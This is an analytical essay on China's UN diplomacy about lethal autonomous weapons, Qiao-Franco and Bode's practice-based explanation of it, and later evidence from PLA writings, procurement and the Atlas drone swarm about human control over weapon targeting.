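# Qiao-Franco and Bode on Chinese military practice and human control of AI weapons

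## What China told the United Nations about autonomous weapons, 2014–2022

China has told the United Nations that it supports a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, something no other major arms producer has done. Over the same years, its industry has built drones and ground robots that need less and less human direction. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, tried to explain why China has done both by examining the competing practices of Chinese actors in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. Any explanation depends on what China asked for, and the only evidence of that is a handful of short papers and one spoken statement at a meeting in Geneva.

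### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by Bode, Huelss and colleagues including Qiao-Franco, starts from this definition. Air-defence systems, guided missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and dive on a target once they find one) have automated parts of targeting for decades, since before the current interest in AI. Such weapons use a target profile, in which engineers describe the target by features a sensor can detect, such as weight, sound or radar signature, and the software looks for a match.

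People who debate these weapons usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person in the loop approves each attack, a person on the loop supervises and can stop the weapon, and a person out of the loop has no part in the attack after launch. These labels can overstate human control. Bode and colleagues note that operators of existing systems often have only a short time to veto a target the software has proposed.

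States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which members add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has held them since 2017. Delegates call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) but have never agreed on a definition. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still counted the definition among the main disagreements.

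Decisions need consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others want. One state can also reduce the time for talks. In 2019 the members gave the group seven days of meetings instead of ten because, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia insisted on it. The only tangible result up to 2022 was a list of 11 non-binding Guiding Principles, which the members adopted in 2019. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons, and one covers human–machine interaction, the division of tasks and decisions between people and a weapon's software.

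### China's four papers

China backed the opening of talks on autonomous weapons in 2013 and, according to Human Rights Watch, attended every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019.

China's first substantial text was its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), which now reads as surprisingly severe. China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, called them "incapable of proportionate decisions", and saw no clear way to hold anyone accountable for their actions. States must already review new weapons for legality, but China pointed out that these reviews differ between countries and that their findings aren't binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol like the 1995 one against blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used such a laser in war. But it dismissed "meaningful human control", the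 phrase on which most supporters of a ban rely, as too vague to replace a strict account of the human role, and wanted a definition before anything else.

In April 2018 China gave the GGE a paper that listed five features of LAWS, discussed later in this section, and dropped its earlier support for a protocol. Kania (2018) noted the omission in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, where she compared the paper with China's earlier one. China instead asked for full consideration of how general legal norms apply, and warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced its desire to negotiate and conclude a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous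 drone swarms.

The announcement put China on a list of 26 states that favoured a ban. At that session, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch found in August 2020 that China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban since.

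China also did not repeat the call in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which covers military AI in general. In that paper, China asks states to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and practise "self-restraint" in research and development. It also asks them not to seek absolute military advantage, a request clearly aimed at the United States.

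China proposed a ban again in August 2022. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which would be prohibited, and acceptable ones, which would be regulated. Unacceptable weapons are those with the five features China listed in 2018, which the paper repeats almost word for word. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with IHL. Each state would decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons.

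### Use or development?

Accounts differ on whether China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons or also their development. A ban on use alone would still let a state design, test, build and stockpile them.

The evidence for the narrower reading is good but comes mostly from one source. In its closing statement on 13 April 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the meeting that China, in answer to its queries, had confirmed that its call "is limited to use only". Wareham also reports that the delegation expressly left out development and production. Kania, too, relied on the Campaign for this point. The campaigners are unlikely to have invented China's reply, since they wanted the broader ban and announced the reply in front of the Chinese delegation. The 2016 paper is consistent with the narrower reading, because the protocol China supported there was to deal with "issues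 related to the use of LAWS".

Bode and colleagues, however, write that China expressed support for a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons, citing the 2021 position paper. That paper contains no such pledge. Its closest statement is an appeal for self-restraint in research, which states practise when there is no ban. Qiao-Franco also told Mare, the Leiden university newspaper, in *Hoe China jojoot met AI* that China had worked at the UN towards binding rules against developing weapons outside human control. Her team observed GGE sessions, where Chinese delegates may have said more than China put in writing.

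Only the 2022 paper leaves open whether the ban would cover development as well as use. In it, China wrote of a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", without mentioning use or development. But it named the blinding-laser protocol as the example to follow, and that protocol forbids states to use the lasers or transfer them to anyone else, but not to develop or make them. Egypt, by contrast, wanted to prohibit acquisition, research, testing, deployment, transfer and use, according to Human Rights Watch. On the written record, China sought a ban on use, and perhaps on transfer, but never clearly asked for one on development.

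### Five features joined by "and"

These are the features in the 2022 wording, each with a letter for convenience:

- L, lethality: the weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- A, autonomy: no human intervention or control occurs "during the entire process of executing a task".
- T, impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can end the operation.
- I, indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
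- E, evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

Does a weapon need all five, or is one enough? China introduced the list with the words "should include but not limited to", which settles nothing. The next paragraph of the paper does settle it, at least for the ban. The weapons China proposed to prohibit are those "with all of the five characteristics". In logical notation, with ∧ for "and", a weapon w falls under the ban only if

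L(w) ∧ A(w) ∧ T(w) ∧ I(w) ∧ E(w).

A weapon falls outside China's definition if it fails to meet any one of the five requirements. The open-ended wording leaves room for a sixth, but adding one could only narrow the definition, so it would not lead to a wider ban. The Red Cross definition has just two requirements: the weapon selects its targets and applies force to them, both without human intervention.

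Three hypothetical weapons show how much the definitions differ. Each has every feature on the list except the one its design rules out, which keeps the comparison fair to the Chinese text.

A recallable drone finds and attacks targets by itself, but an operator at base can call it home. It does not meet criterion T, that the weapon cannot be stopped. It probably does not meet criterion A either, that people have no control during the whole task, because someone who can end the mission has some control over it. This makes T nearly redundant, since a weapon that meets A cannot be stopped. By the same reasoning, the ban would not cover any weapon with a working off-switch, which includes every weapon with a person on the loop.

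The radar hunter has no such switch. After launch it flies until it detects an air-defence radar's emissions, then dives on the antenna. It attacks nothing else, so it does not meet condition I, although the explosion may well kill the crew. China wanted the GGE to treat weapons against equipment separately from weapons against people, which supports the same conclusion.

The frozen drone is the worst of the three. Nobody can recall it, and it attacks whatever moves. But its engineers locked the software before launch, so it learns nothing in flight and does not meet condition E.

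| | Recallable drone | Radar hunter | Frozen drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: lethal payload | yes | yes | yes |
| A: no human control throughout | doubtful | yes | yes |
| T: nobody can stop it | no | yes | yes |
| I: attacks regardless of target | yes | no | yes |
| E: learns beyond expectation | yes | yes | no |
| Chinese ban applies | no | no | no |
| Red Cross definition applies | yes | yes | yes |

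All three select and attack targets without human intervention, so they meet the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons, but China's proposed ban would not cover any of them.

The radar hunter and the frozen drone also fail China's test for acceptable weapons, because nobody can suspend them. They fall into neither category, and the paper has no rule for them. A reader could take the five features as the clearest case of an unacceptable weapon and suppose that China would condemn any weapon outside human control, but the proposed legal instrument would still cover only weapons with all five. IHL already forbids the use of the frozen drone and every other weapon with feature I, because such weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. A ban on using five-feature weapons would therefore mostly forbid what is already unlawful.

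### The case for a narrow definition

China gave its own reasons in the 2022 paper. It said that the technology behind these weapons has civilian uses, and that more states would find something to object to as the discussion widened. It also argued that autonomy at one stage of an attack (observation, orientation, decision or action) does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could deprive states of legitimate means of defence. In China's view, drones that only gather intelligence raise no humanitarian concern, however autonomous they are.

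China's position is partly reasonable. Bode and colleagues criticize its definition but grant that it offers conceptual clarity, and delegates can tell what it means more easily than they can with "meaningful human control". Other states have also defined these weapons narrowly. Greece described them as weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that can learn, which are two of China's five features, and France reserved the term for weapons without any human supervision once active. A narrow ban that the major powers can sign may also be more useful than a broad one they will block, since the forum works by consensus.

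Russia and the United States still opposed a binding instrument in 2022, four years after China submitted its narrow definition. This weakens the last argument, because the narrow definition had not won their agreement.

China's defence of the lethality requirement is weaker still. China argued that moving the discussion away from lethality would run against the purpose of the CCW, but the CCW protocol it cites as a model bans a weapon that blinds people without killing them. Estonia told the other delegations that lethality does not define any weapon system, autonomous or otherwise.

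Kania made the main objection in 2018, arguing that such a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising every autonomous weapon that lacks even one of the features in China's diplomatic definition. She compared that definition with one in a 2011 dictionary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The dictionary defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This is roughly as broad as the Red Cross's definition, and the diplomats' later definition is much narrower.

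States are building the weapons in between. Bode and colleagues write that China's CH-901 and WS-43 loitering munitions can reportedly fly, identify targets and locate them on their own. Nothing suggests that either has all five features. Gerald Mako makes the same objection in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) and finds that the threshold did not change in China's statements through 2025.

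Chinese delegates do not accept that the definition is narrow. Some told Qiao-Franco and Bode in interviews that technology is moving so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon be real, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. A forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, reproduces the passage. The delegates may be right about the speed, but a weapon without oversight meets only A and T. The ban would not cover it unless it also killed without regard to target and learned to do things its makers had not expected.

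## How Qiao-Franco and Bode explained China's position in 2023

Kania described the gap between China's call for a ban and its narrow definition as "strategic ambiguity", which suggests that someone in Beijing planned it. Qiao-Franco and Bode instead argued that Chinese actors in different areas of work have different ideas of how much a person should control a weapon, and that these ideas pull the country's position in different directions. Their argument draws on a theory Bode had worked on for years, which holds that engineers and soldiers, as well as diplomats, make international norms.

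Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, leads AutoNorms, a project that began in August 2020 with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. Qiao-Franco, one of its senior researchers, works on Chinese foreign policy and arms control and now teaches at Radboud University in Nijmegen. The project studies how using autonomous and AI technology in weapons changes norms on the use of force. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Ruigrok's 2026 profile of Bode for the Council, lists the countries the project covers as China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The project's progress report to January 2025, *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, also lists France and India. It is on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds.

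### How a weapon makes a norm

In this work, a norm is an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. It doesn't have to be written down or be good. In Ruigrok's profile, Bode gives the example of slavery, which people once treated as normal.

Scholars of international relations usually look for new norms in public argument, such as campaigns, UN debates or treaty texts. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) criticised the standard models for favouring such deliberation over practice, meaning what people do in their work. The criticism applies well to weapons because armies often use them for decades before diplomats discuss them, as happened with landmines.

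Suppose a company is building a gun that defends a ship against missiles. Its engineers have to decide how broad to make the target profile. A broad profile lets fewer missiles through but also matches more things that aren't missiles, so the engineers are weighing the risk of losing the ship against the risk of killing bystanders, even if no one describes the choice that way. They also decide what the operator sees on the screen and how many seconds the operator has to object. Instructors then train crews to work within those limits and to trust the output to a certain degree. The crews drill, the ship deploys, and other navies buy similar guns. After twenty years, this division of work between person and machine has become the normal way to defend a ship, without any government having to announce that it was acceptable.

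The Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms?*, which announces a lecture by Bode, summarises her view that public debate mostly ignores the norm that has already formed and occasionally endorses it, and that in both cases the norm survives without anyone examining it. According to CORDIS, states also say that existing weapons are irrelevant to the debate because they have human operators. Bode and colleagues report that US delegates went as far as endorsing the norm, presenting the Phalanx and Aegis air-defence systems as models of appropriate human–machine interaction. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) objects that the UN debate treats autonomous weapons as a future problem, when existing weapons have already shaped how states think about human control.

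### What happened to the operators of air-defence systems

The project's best evidence for the theory comes from air defence. An air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles, identifies threats and can shoot them down. At least 89 militaries have one. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems worldwide and closely examined four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Three of the cases involved airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. The fourth was a series of incidents in which American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft.

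They found that as designers handed more tasks to the machine, the operator moved from active control to passive supervision. The operator's only remaining task is to watch a fast, complicated system and notice the one time it is wrong, which is nearly impossible. Bode told Ruigrok that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds to decide.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for control that is more than nominal. Operators must understand how the system chooses its targets, including its known weaknesses, such as a tendency to misclassify what the radar is tracking. They must also know enough about the situation around them and be able to question the machine's output instead of over-trusting it. Bode and Watts want international law to include these conditions as limits on what anyone may build.

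Qiao-Franco and Bode assume that an operator can also abort an attack. China's 2022 paper, by contrast, relies heavily on the power to suspend a weapon. An operator who has an abort button but doesn't know why the screen shows an airliner as a hostile jet meets China's requirement on suspension but none of the three conditions.

The study is convincing on how a person can lose control of a weapon while still sitting at its console, but less so on norms. Bode and Watts chose the four systems because they had failed, so the cases cannot show how often a supervisor catches a mistake. Specialists knew about the problem and militaries changed some of their tactics, but nobody reconsidered the trend towards more automation. Bode and Watts infer from this that militaries have come to see the operator's reduced role as appropriate. But a navy may keep such a system because no crew can plot the path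 of an incoming missile by hand in ten seconds, in which case it tolerates the operator's small role without necessarily approving of it.

### Four areas of practice in China

Qiao-Franco and Bode applied this way of thinking to China. They write in their abstract that China's understanding of human–machine interaction "encompasses many shades of grey", and they do not claim to have found a Chinese model of human control. They trace China's position to competing practices in four areas of work. On their account, the narrow definition of LAWS also serves a domestic purpose. It separates these weapons from the uses of AI that China calls "beneficial", so the country can oppose the weapons while promoting the technology.

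Other work by Qiao-Franco, Bode and their colleagues describes who does what in these areas, though much of it deals with civilian AI. The fullest account is *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a report for a research centre at Leiden University.

In the economy, the main actors are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, local governments and companies. Local governments offer AI firms grants, tax relief, subsidised loans and cheap land. China also has 17 AI pilot zones where companies may bypass certain rules that would slow them down. These actors treat machine autonomy as a source of growth and deal with harms as they appear. This approach favours a narrow ban, because a broad one might cover technology that the same firms sell to civilians. China cited the technology's civilian uses as a reason for its definition in 2022.

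The Ministry of Science and Technology, like the industry ministry, leans towards light regulation, and Chinese laboratories have made rapid progress in fields with obvious military uses, such as image recognition. But in 2019 the science ministry set up an expert committee to write an ethical framework for AI research, with members from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University. Chinese researchers and entrepreneurs meet their foreign counterparts more often than officials do, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek think this helps explain why Chinese rules on AI resemble foreign ones in places. The strictest regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose main concern is what people see online.

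In defence, the PLA and the arms makers plan for "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for war built on AI and autonomy, and develop weapons for it. They see autonomy as a military advantage, so they have reason to favour a definition that leaves such weapons unrestricted. Bode and colleagues suspect that this preference may prevail whatever the diplomats intend, because technological momentum and investment may make autonomous weapons impossible to stop.

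Diplomacy pulls China most clearly towards a ban. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes the position papers, its delegates speak at the GGE, and China has courted developing countries, many of which want stricter law. These practices produce the language of human control in the position papers. Even here the pull looks modest, as Bode and colleagues sat in on GGE sessions and saw no clear sense of urgency in the Chinese delegation about a binding instrument. Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that China's international initiatives on civilian AI and data impose no specific commitments but help China to claim the moral high ground.

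If these accounts are right, the actors who favour autonomy have an advantage over those who favour restraint, because they have budgets, factories and weapons. The actors who favour restraint have mostly produced documents, the strictest of which cover websites and apps rather than weapons.

### Why China would want a ban at all

In their comparison of China, Russia and the United States, Bode and colleagues explain China's motives more conventionally, by its rivalry with the United States. After watching American forces defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and use drones across the Middle East after 2001, many Chinese analysts concluded that the United States led the world in applying AI and robotics to war. China's 2021 position paper warns that technologically advanced states could use AI weapons to start wars or pursue hegemony. A ban might hold those states back. On this reading, China worries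 much more about facing a better-armed adversary in the near future than about machines escaping human control.

Fear of American technology explains why China would support a ban, but not why it would support the one it proposed. A treaty that covers only weapons with all five of China's features would hardly restrain the United States, whose weapons can fall outside the definition just as China's can. If fear were the only motive, China should have asked for a broad definition. One possible explanation, which is roughly what Qiao-Franco and Bode propose, is that officials who worry about the United States had to compromise on the text with others who wanted to protect Chinese programmes. Another is that China never expected the ban to restrain anyone and valued the proposal for how it looked. The United States openly opposed negotiating new law, so China could call for a ban with little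 risk of having to live under one.

China's domestic record is inconclusive. Bode and colleagues found no published Chinese law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, and little information on whether the PLA was working on its own restrictions. They did find a growing set of civilian rules and guidelines on AI ethics, including 2019 governance principles for "responsible AI" and 2020 guidelines for national standards, but they left open whether such restraint would spread to the military. That question was still open in April 2026, when Bode told Ruigrok how it might happen. A developer could build a system to comply with civilian regulations, and if the military adopted it, some of the constraints would come with it.

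That route exists, but it probably transfers little that is relevant to weapons. The binding civilian rules that Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. For instance, they require providers to label synthetic content and avoid discrimination. An engineer can't use a rule on labelling fake videos to decide how many seconds an operator should have to reject a target.

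### The view from outside

Researchers cannot attend Chinese military exercises, so the AutoNorms team uses other sources, which Ruigrok describes. Its members observe UN meetings, talk informally with diplomats and join closed expert sessions where they may not reveal who said what. They read manufacturers' press releases, brochures and interviews. They also compare military systems with similar civilian ones, for which technical documents are easier to find. For the article on China, Qiao-Franco and Bode also interviewed Chinese delegates.

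These methods are sensible, and they work well for studying diplomacy because a researcher in the room in Geneva is watching the practice itself, but they work badly for studying defence. The maker of a loitering munition writes its brochure to persuade buyers. The brochure doesn't cover what the crew learned in training, how long they have to veto a target, or whether an officer would ever blame them for trusting the machine. In Bode's theory, norms form from these details. Applying the theory means looking past what states say to what their engineers and operators do, but most of the available evidence on the Chinese military still consists of statements and publications.

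Bode told Ruigrok that after major failures of air-defence systems, more people spoke out and more reports appeared. But the four systems that she and Watts examined closely were American or Soviet designs, so they provide no direct evidence of how the PLA divides work between its operators and machines.

### From many views to one position

Even if Chinese firms, scientists, soldiers and diplomats disagree about autonomy, someone still has to decide what single position the delegation will present at the GGE, and a list of competing practices doesn't show how. The same practices could have led China to call for a broad ban, call for no ban, or stay silent. The progress report on CORDIS says only that China's position "ambiguously" reflects the normative positions of various actors in Chinese society.

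A unified government could have produced the same result. If a small group of leaders wanted to look responsible abroad and keep its options at home, it would support a ban but define the weapons so narrowly that it gave up nothing. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, lean towards this kind of explanation and see a strategic use of ambiguity. The call for a ban and the drone-swarm contest of 13 April 2018 could have come from two organisations that had not consulted each other, or from one government that wanted both.

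Qiao-Franco and van Beek offer some evidence against the unified version. They describe AI policy in China as fragmented, with ministries competing for influence and wide discretion for those who carry out policy. They write that neither Xi Jinping nor the Communist Party seems to intervene directly in the specifics. Influence also shifts over time, as public backlash against some uses of AI strengthens the regulators who want tighter control, while foreign competition strengthens the ministries that want to loosen it. This at least begins to explain how one side prevails, and it is consistent with Bode's remark to Ruigrok that China sought more room to develop these weapons as its relations with the United States changed.

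Qiao-Franco and van Beek write mostly about civilian AI. The armed forces answer to the Party, not to the ministries of science or industry, so loose control over chatbots is weak evidence of loose control over weapons. Qiao-Franco and van Beek do mention one place where the different interests meet, a leading group on science and technology. It includes representatives of the Party, the military and the ministries, and it guides the ministries that draft AI policy. Records of its discussions would be better evidence than brochures.

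Qiaochu Zhang, of the European University Institute in Florence, takes up the missing step in *Different fields, different appropriateness?* (2025), which examines how a state forms its stance on AI governance before presenting it abroad. Zhang draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as a set of fields, each with its own stakes and hierarchy. Zhang finds three such fields in China: security, technology and diplomacy. Views of appropriate AI governance differ between them because different issues are at stake and different actors dominate. Two mechanisms then combine these views into a national position, while the actors compete to influence the outcome.

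Zhang's account makes an important improvement on the 2023 article by considering power. If one actor dominates a field, its practices matter more than everyone else's. Zhang also treats China as a "least-likely" case, meaning one where a researcher would least expect to find competing views of AI governance. If several views compete even in a centralised one-party state, they probably compete in other states too.

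Zhang writes about AI governance in general, however, and an account of how China reached its view on AI as a whole may not hold for weapons, where the military has more at stake and more to hide. The article is also not an independent check on Qiao-Franco and Bode. The same European Research Council grant funded both, and Nadibaidze and Bode (2025), in *Map of Practices*, a publication from a follow-on project, name both Zhang and Qiao-Franco among the people involved. So far, the main evidence that competing practices produced China's position on autonomous weapons has come from researchers who started with the idea that practices make norms, though they may still be right.

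### Inside or outside the UN talks

Qiao-Franco and Bode hoped that their findings would suggest ways to reach consensus in Geneva, where talks had stalled. Their explanation gives negotiators some reason for hope, because if China's position is the result of a contest rather than a settled plan, other states can do more than accept it or wait. They can try to strengthen the people in China who want more human control, for example through the scientists and engineers who already talk to foreign colleagues.

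In the same year, Qiao-Franco and Bode also proposed a quite different remedy. In the comparison of the three powers, written with Huelss, Nadibaidze and Watts, they argued that a state or group of states should lead a process outside the CCW, and that an agreement on legal norms would be valuable even if China, Russia and the United States stayed away. Such a treaty could avoid the veto and adopt a much broader definition than China's, but it would not, at least at first, bind the three countries whose weapons they had studied.

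## What the Chinese military writes about command and what it builds, 2018–2026

Qiao-Franco and Bode had much better evidence about China's diplomats than about its soldiers, but more evidence about the soldiers has since come out. One researcher has searched eight years of the PLA's newspaper for articles on AI and command, others have gone through thousands of PLA purchasing notices, and state television has shown a drone swarm attacking a target. The newspaper's writers insist that a human commander makes the final decision, but Chinese engineers are building weapons that may leave a person very little time to make it.

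### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a move from mechanisation (better machines) through informatisation (networks and data) to intelligentisation (AI and other new technology). This modernisation follows a doctrine that treats information as the decisive element of modern war, according to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as sensors, communications and command posts. The PLA wants AI to find those points and to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it.

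In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) writes that the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027 include pursuing the stages of informatisation and intelligentisation in parallel, and that the next milestone is 2035. The Chinese analysts Yuan cites want AI to help with every step of a military decision, from sensing and judgement to decision and action, which leaves the commander's role open.

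AI could make senior commanders more powerful. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) interprets the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book from China's National Defense University, as taking this view and presenting AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions rather than delegate them.

### The commander in the *PLA Daily*

The *PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which heads the armed forces. Its writers answer more simply that the machine assists and the commander decides. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 to find out how often they give this answer.

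Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, first used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, then searched for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, so the counts measure how often certain phrases appear, not what each article argues. An article about how a foreign army keeps a human in the loop might also have counted.

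| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentisation or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim takes the second row as a sign that the paper repeats its message increasingly often. But articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the number making this claim grew little faster than the number on the subject. As a share of all AI coverage, the claim rose from about one article in 21 to about one in 16. PLA writers seem to have kept an old position as enthusiasm for AI grew. Their persistence is still informative, since they could have quietly dropped it.

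Their main reason is responsibility. A 2025 article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war, so AI cannot settle who holds command. Such operational arguments outnumber arguments from Party control by well over 20 to one, a surprising ratio for an army that answers to the Party. Lim does not conclude from this that the Party is unimportant. Officers who defend the commander's role in professional language may also be defending their own standing against algorithms or political interference.

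Lim also warns that the newspaper publishes nothing without authorisation. Its articles are good evidence of the position the institution endorses, but they cannot show what officers privately believe, and they are even weaker evidence of how officers use weapons.

Even if every officer believed that commanders must keep final authority, that principle would not rule out weapons that meet the Red Cross definition of autonomous. When PLA writers discuss autonomy, they describe commanders who delegate a limited amount of it and keep the power to intervene. A commander who sends a swarm to destroy the vehicles in a valley has made a decision and is responsible for it, even if software then picks every vehicle.

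Lim's data end in June 2026, before a series of articles complaining about slow approvals. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that at least four articles in the *PLA Daily* since 30 July have argued for giving frontline commanders more freedom. In October, two authors wrote that forces in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a frontline unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, but wanted major operations to stay under central command. In November, two air force researchers described Ukraine's Delta system, which shares targeting data with small units. Troops can hit a target in their area without asking again if a superior has already delegated the authority.

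These authors write about delegation from one officer to another. But a commander might also authorise an autonomous weapon by giving it advance permission to strike within an area, and the argument from speed supports delegating to a weapon as well as it supports delegating to an officer.

### What the PLA buys

Purchases are stronger evidence than articles because someone has to pay for them. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The PLA published 1,039 such notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20 percent, although McFaul, Bresnick and Chou report 16 percent.

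China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes the Atlas drone swarm, won 90 of the contracts, more than any other state-owned company. But 243 of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that report no state ownership. Such companies often advertise technology with both civilian and military uses, which supports the diplomats' point that a broad ban could also affect civilian technology.

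Most of the contracts appear to be small. The 2,090 notices that include a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which might buy software or a study but not a fleet of drones. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won a contract to develop a "mission reconstruction model" for swarms of underwater vehicles. The contract's title doesn't indicate whether the vehicles carry weapons or whether a person approves an attack. The notices also exclude classified contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive weapons.

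Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of purchasing, more than 9,000 requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in the same two years. They found no requests for major weapons. Most of the requests on targeting were for software to find, identify and track targets, and a few were for assessing damage afterwards, so they concern the work before and after an attack more than the attack itself. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. This shows only that someone in the PLA wanted such a system, but CETC now advertises a swarm of about that size.

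### From loitering munitions to Atlas

Accounts of Chinese weapons often don't distinguish between what units have in service, what engineers have demonstrated and what manufacturers advertise. Most of the boldest claims about autonomy come from advertising.

Public evidence of autonomy is thinnest for equipment already in use. *When Drones Swoop* (China Military Online, August 2026) presents footage of PLA Army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat, without explaining who or what chose the target. The armed drones that China exports, such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4, are mainly remotely piloted, according to Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). Their autonomy is limited to navigation and basic targeting functions. The GJ-11, a stealth drone meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft, has more autonomy but had only reached operational testing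 by June 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, China put uncrewed vehicles and aircraft at the centre of its military parade in September 2025, but a parade does not show how much a machine can do by itself.

Loitering munitions were among the main examples of Chinese weapons with autonomous functions in 2023, when Qiao-Franco and Bode published their article. Bode and colleagues named the CM-501, the CH-901 and the WS-43. They cited one source for these models' reported functions, and attacking is not on the list. If a person still has to order the attack, none of the three is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition.

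Attention has since moved to swarms. On 25 March 2026, state television showed what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes a test in which the system picked out a command vehicle from among three similar-looking targets on a range and launched drones that struck it. An engineer announced that the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that "an autonomous strike" would follow. Telling three objects apart on a range is much easier than recognising a command vehicle on a road full of lorries and ambulances.

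CCTV also reported that a single operator can control up to 96 drones, which would be two full loads, since each launch vehicle carries 48. Mako writes that one operator directed up to 96 in the demonstration, but CCTV gave that number as a capacity and described a strike on one vehicle.

Suppose that the operator had to approve an attack by each drone separately, and took ten seconds each time, the time that Bode said some air-defence operators have to decide. For n drones and t seconds per approval, the total is

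n × t = 96 × 10 = 960 seconds, or 16 minutes.

A launch vehicle releases one drone every three seconds and is empty in under two and a half minutes, which would give the operator time for 14 approvals. That number is only a calculation, and Atlas may work differently. Some of the drones may be scouts or jammers, which don't attack, and the operator may approve targets in groups or approve only the mission as a whole. An army that wanted separate approvals could assign more operators or attack more slowly, but it would lose much of the advantage of a swarm. The easy solution is to let each approval cover more, until the operator is supervising the attack rather than deciding on its targets.

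CETC's engineers went further, claiming in a state television video that their drone swarm can complete its mission "even with zero signal" and "without human controls" (quoted in Hosford, 2026, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*). If the mission includes attacks, the swarm would not be an acceptable weapon under China's own 2022 paper, because nobody could recall or suspend it once an enemy had jammed the link.

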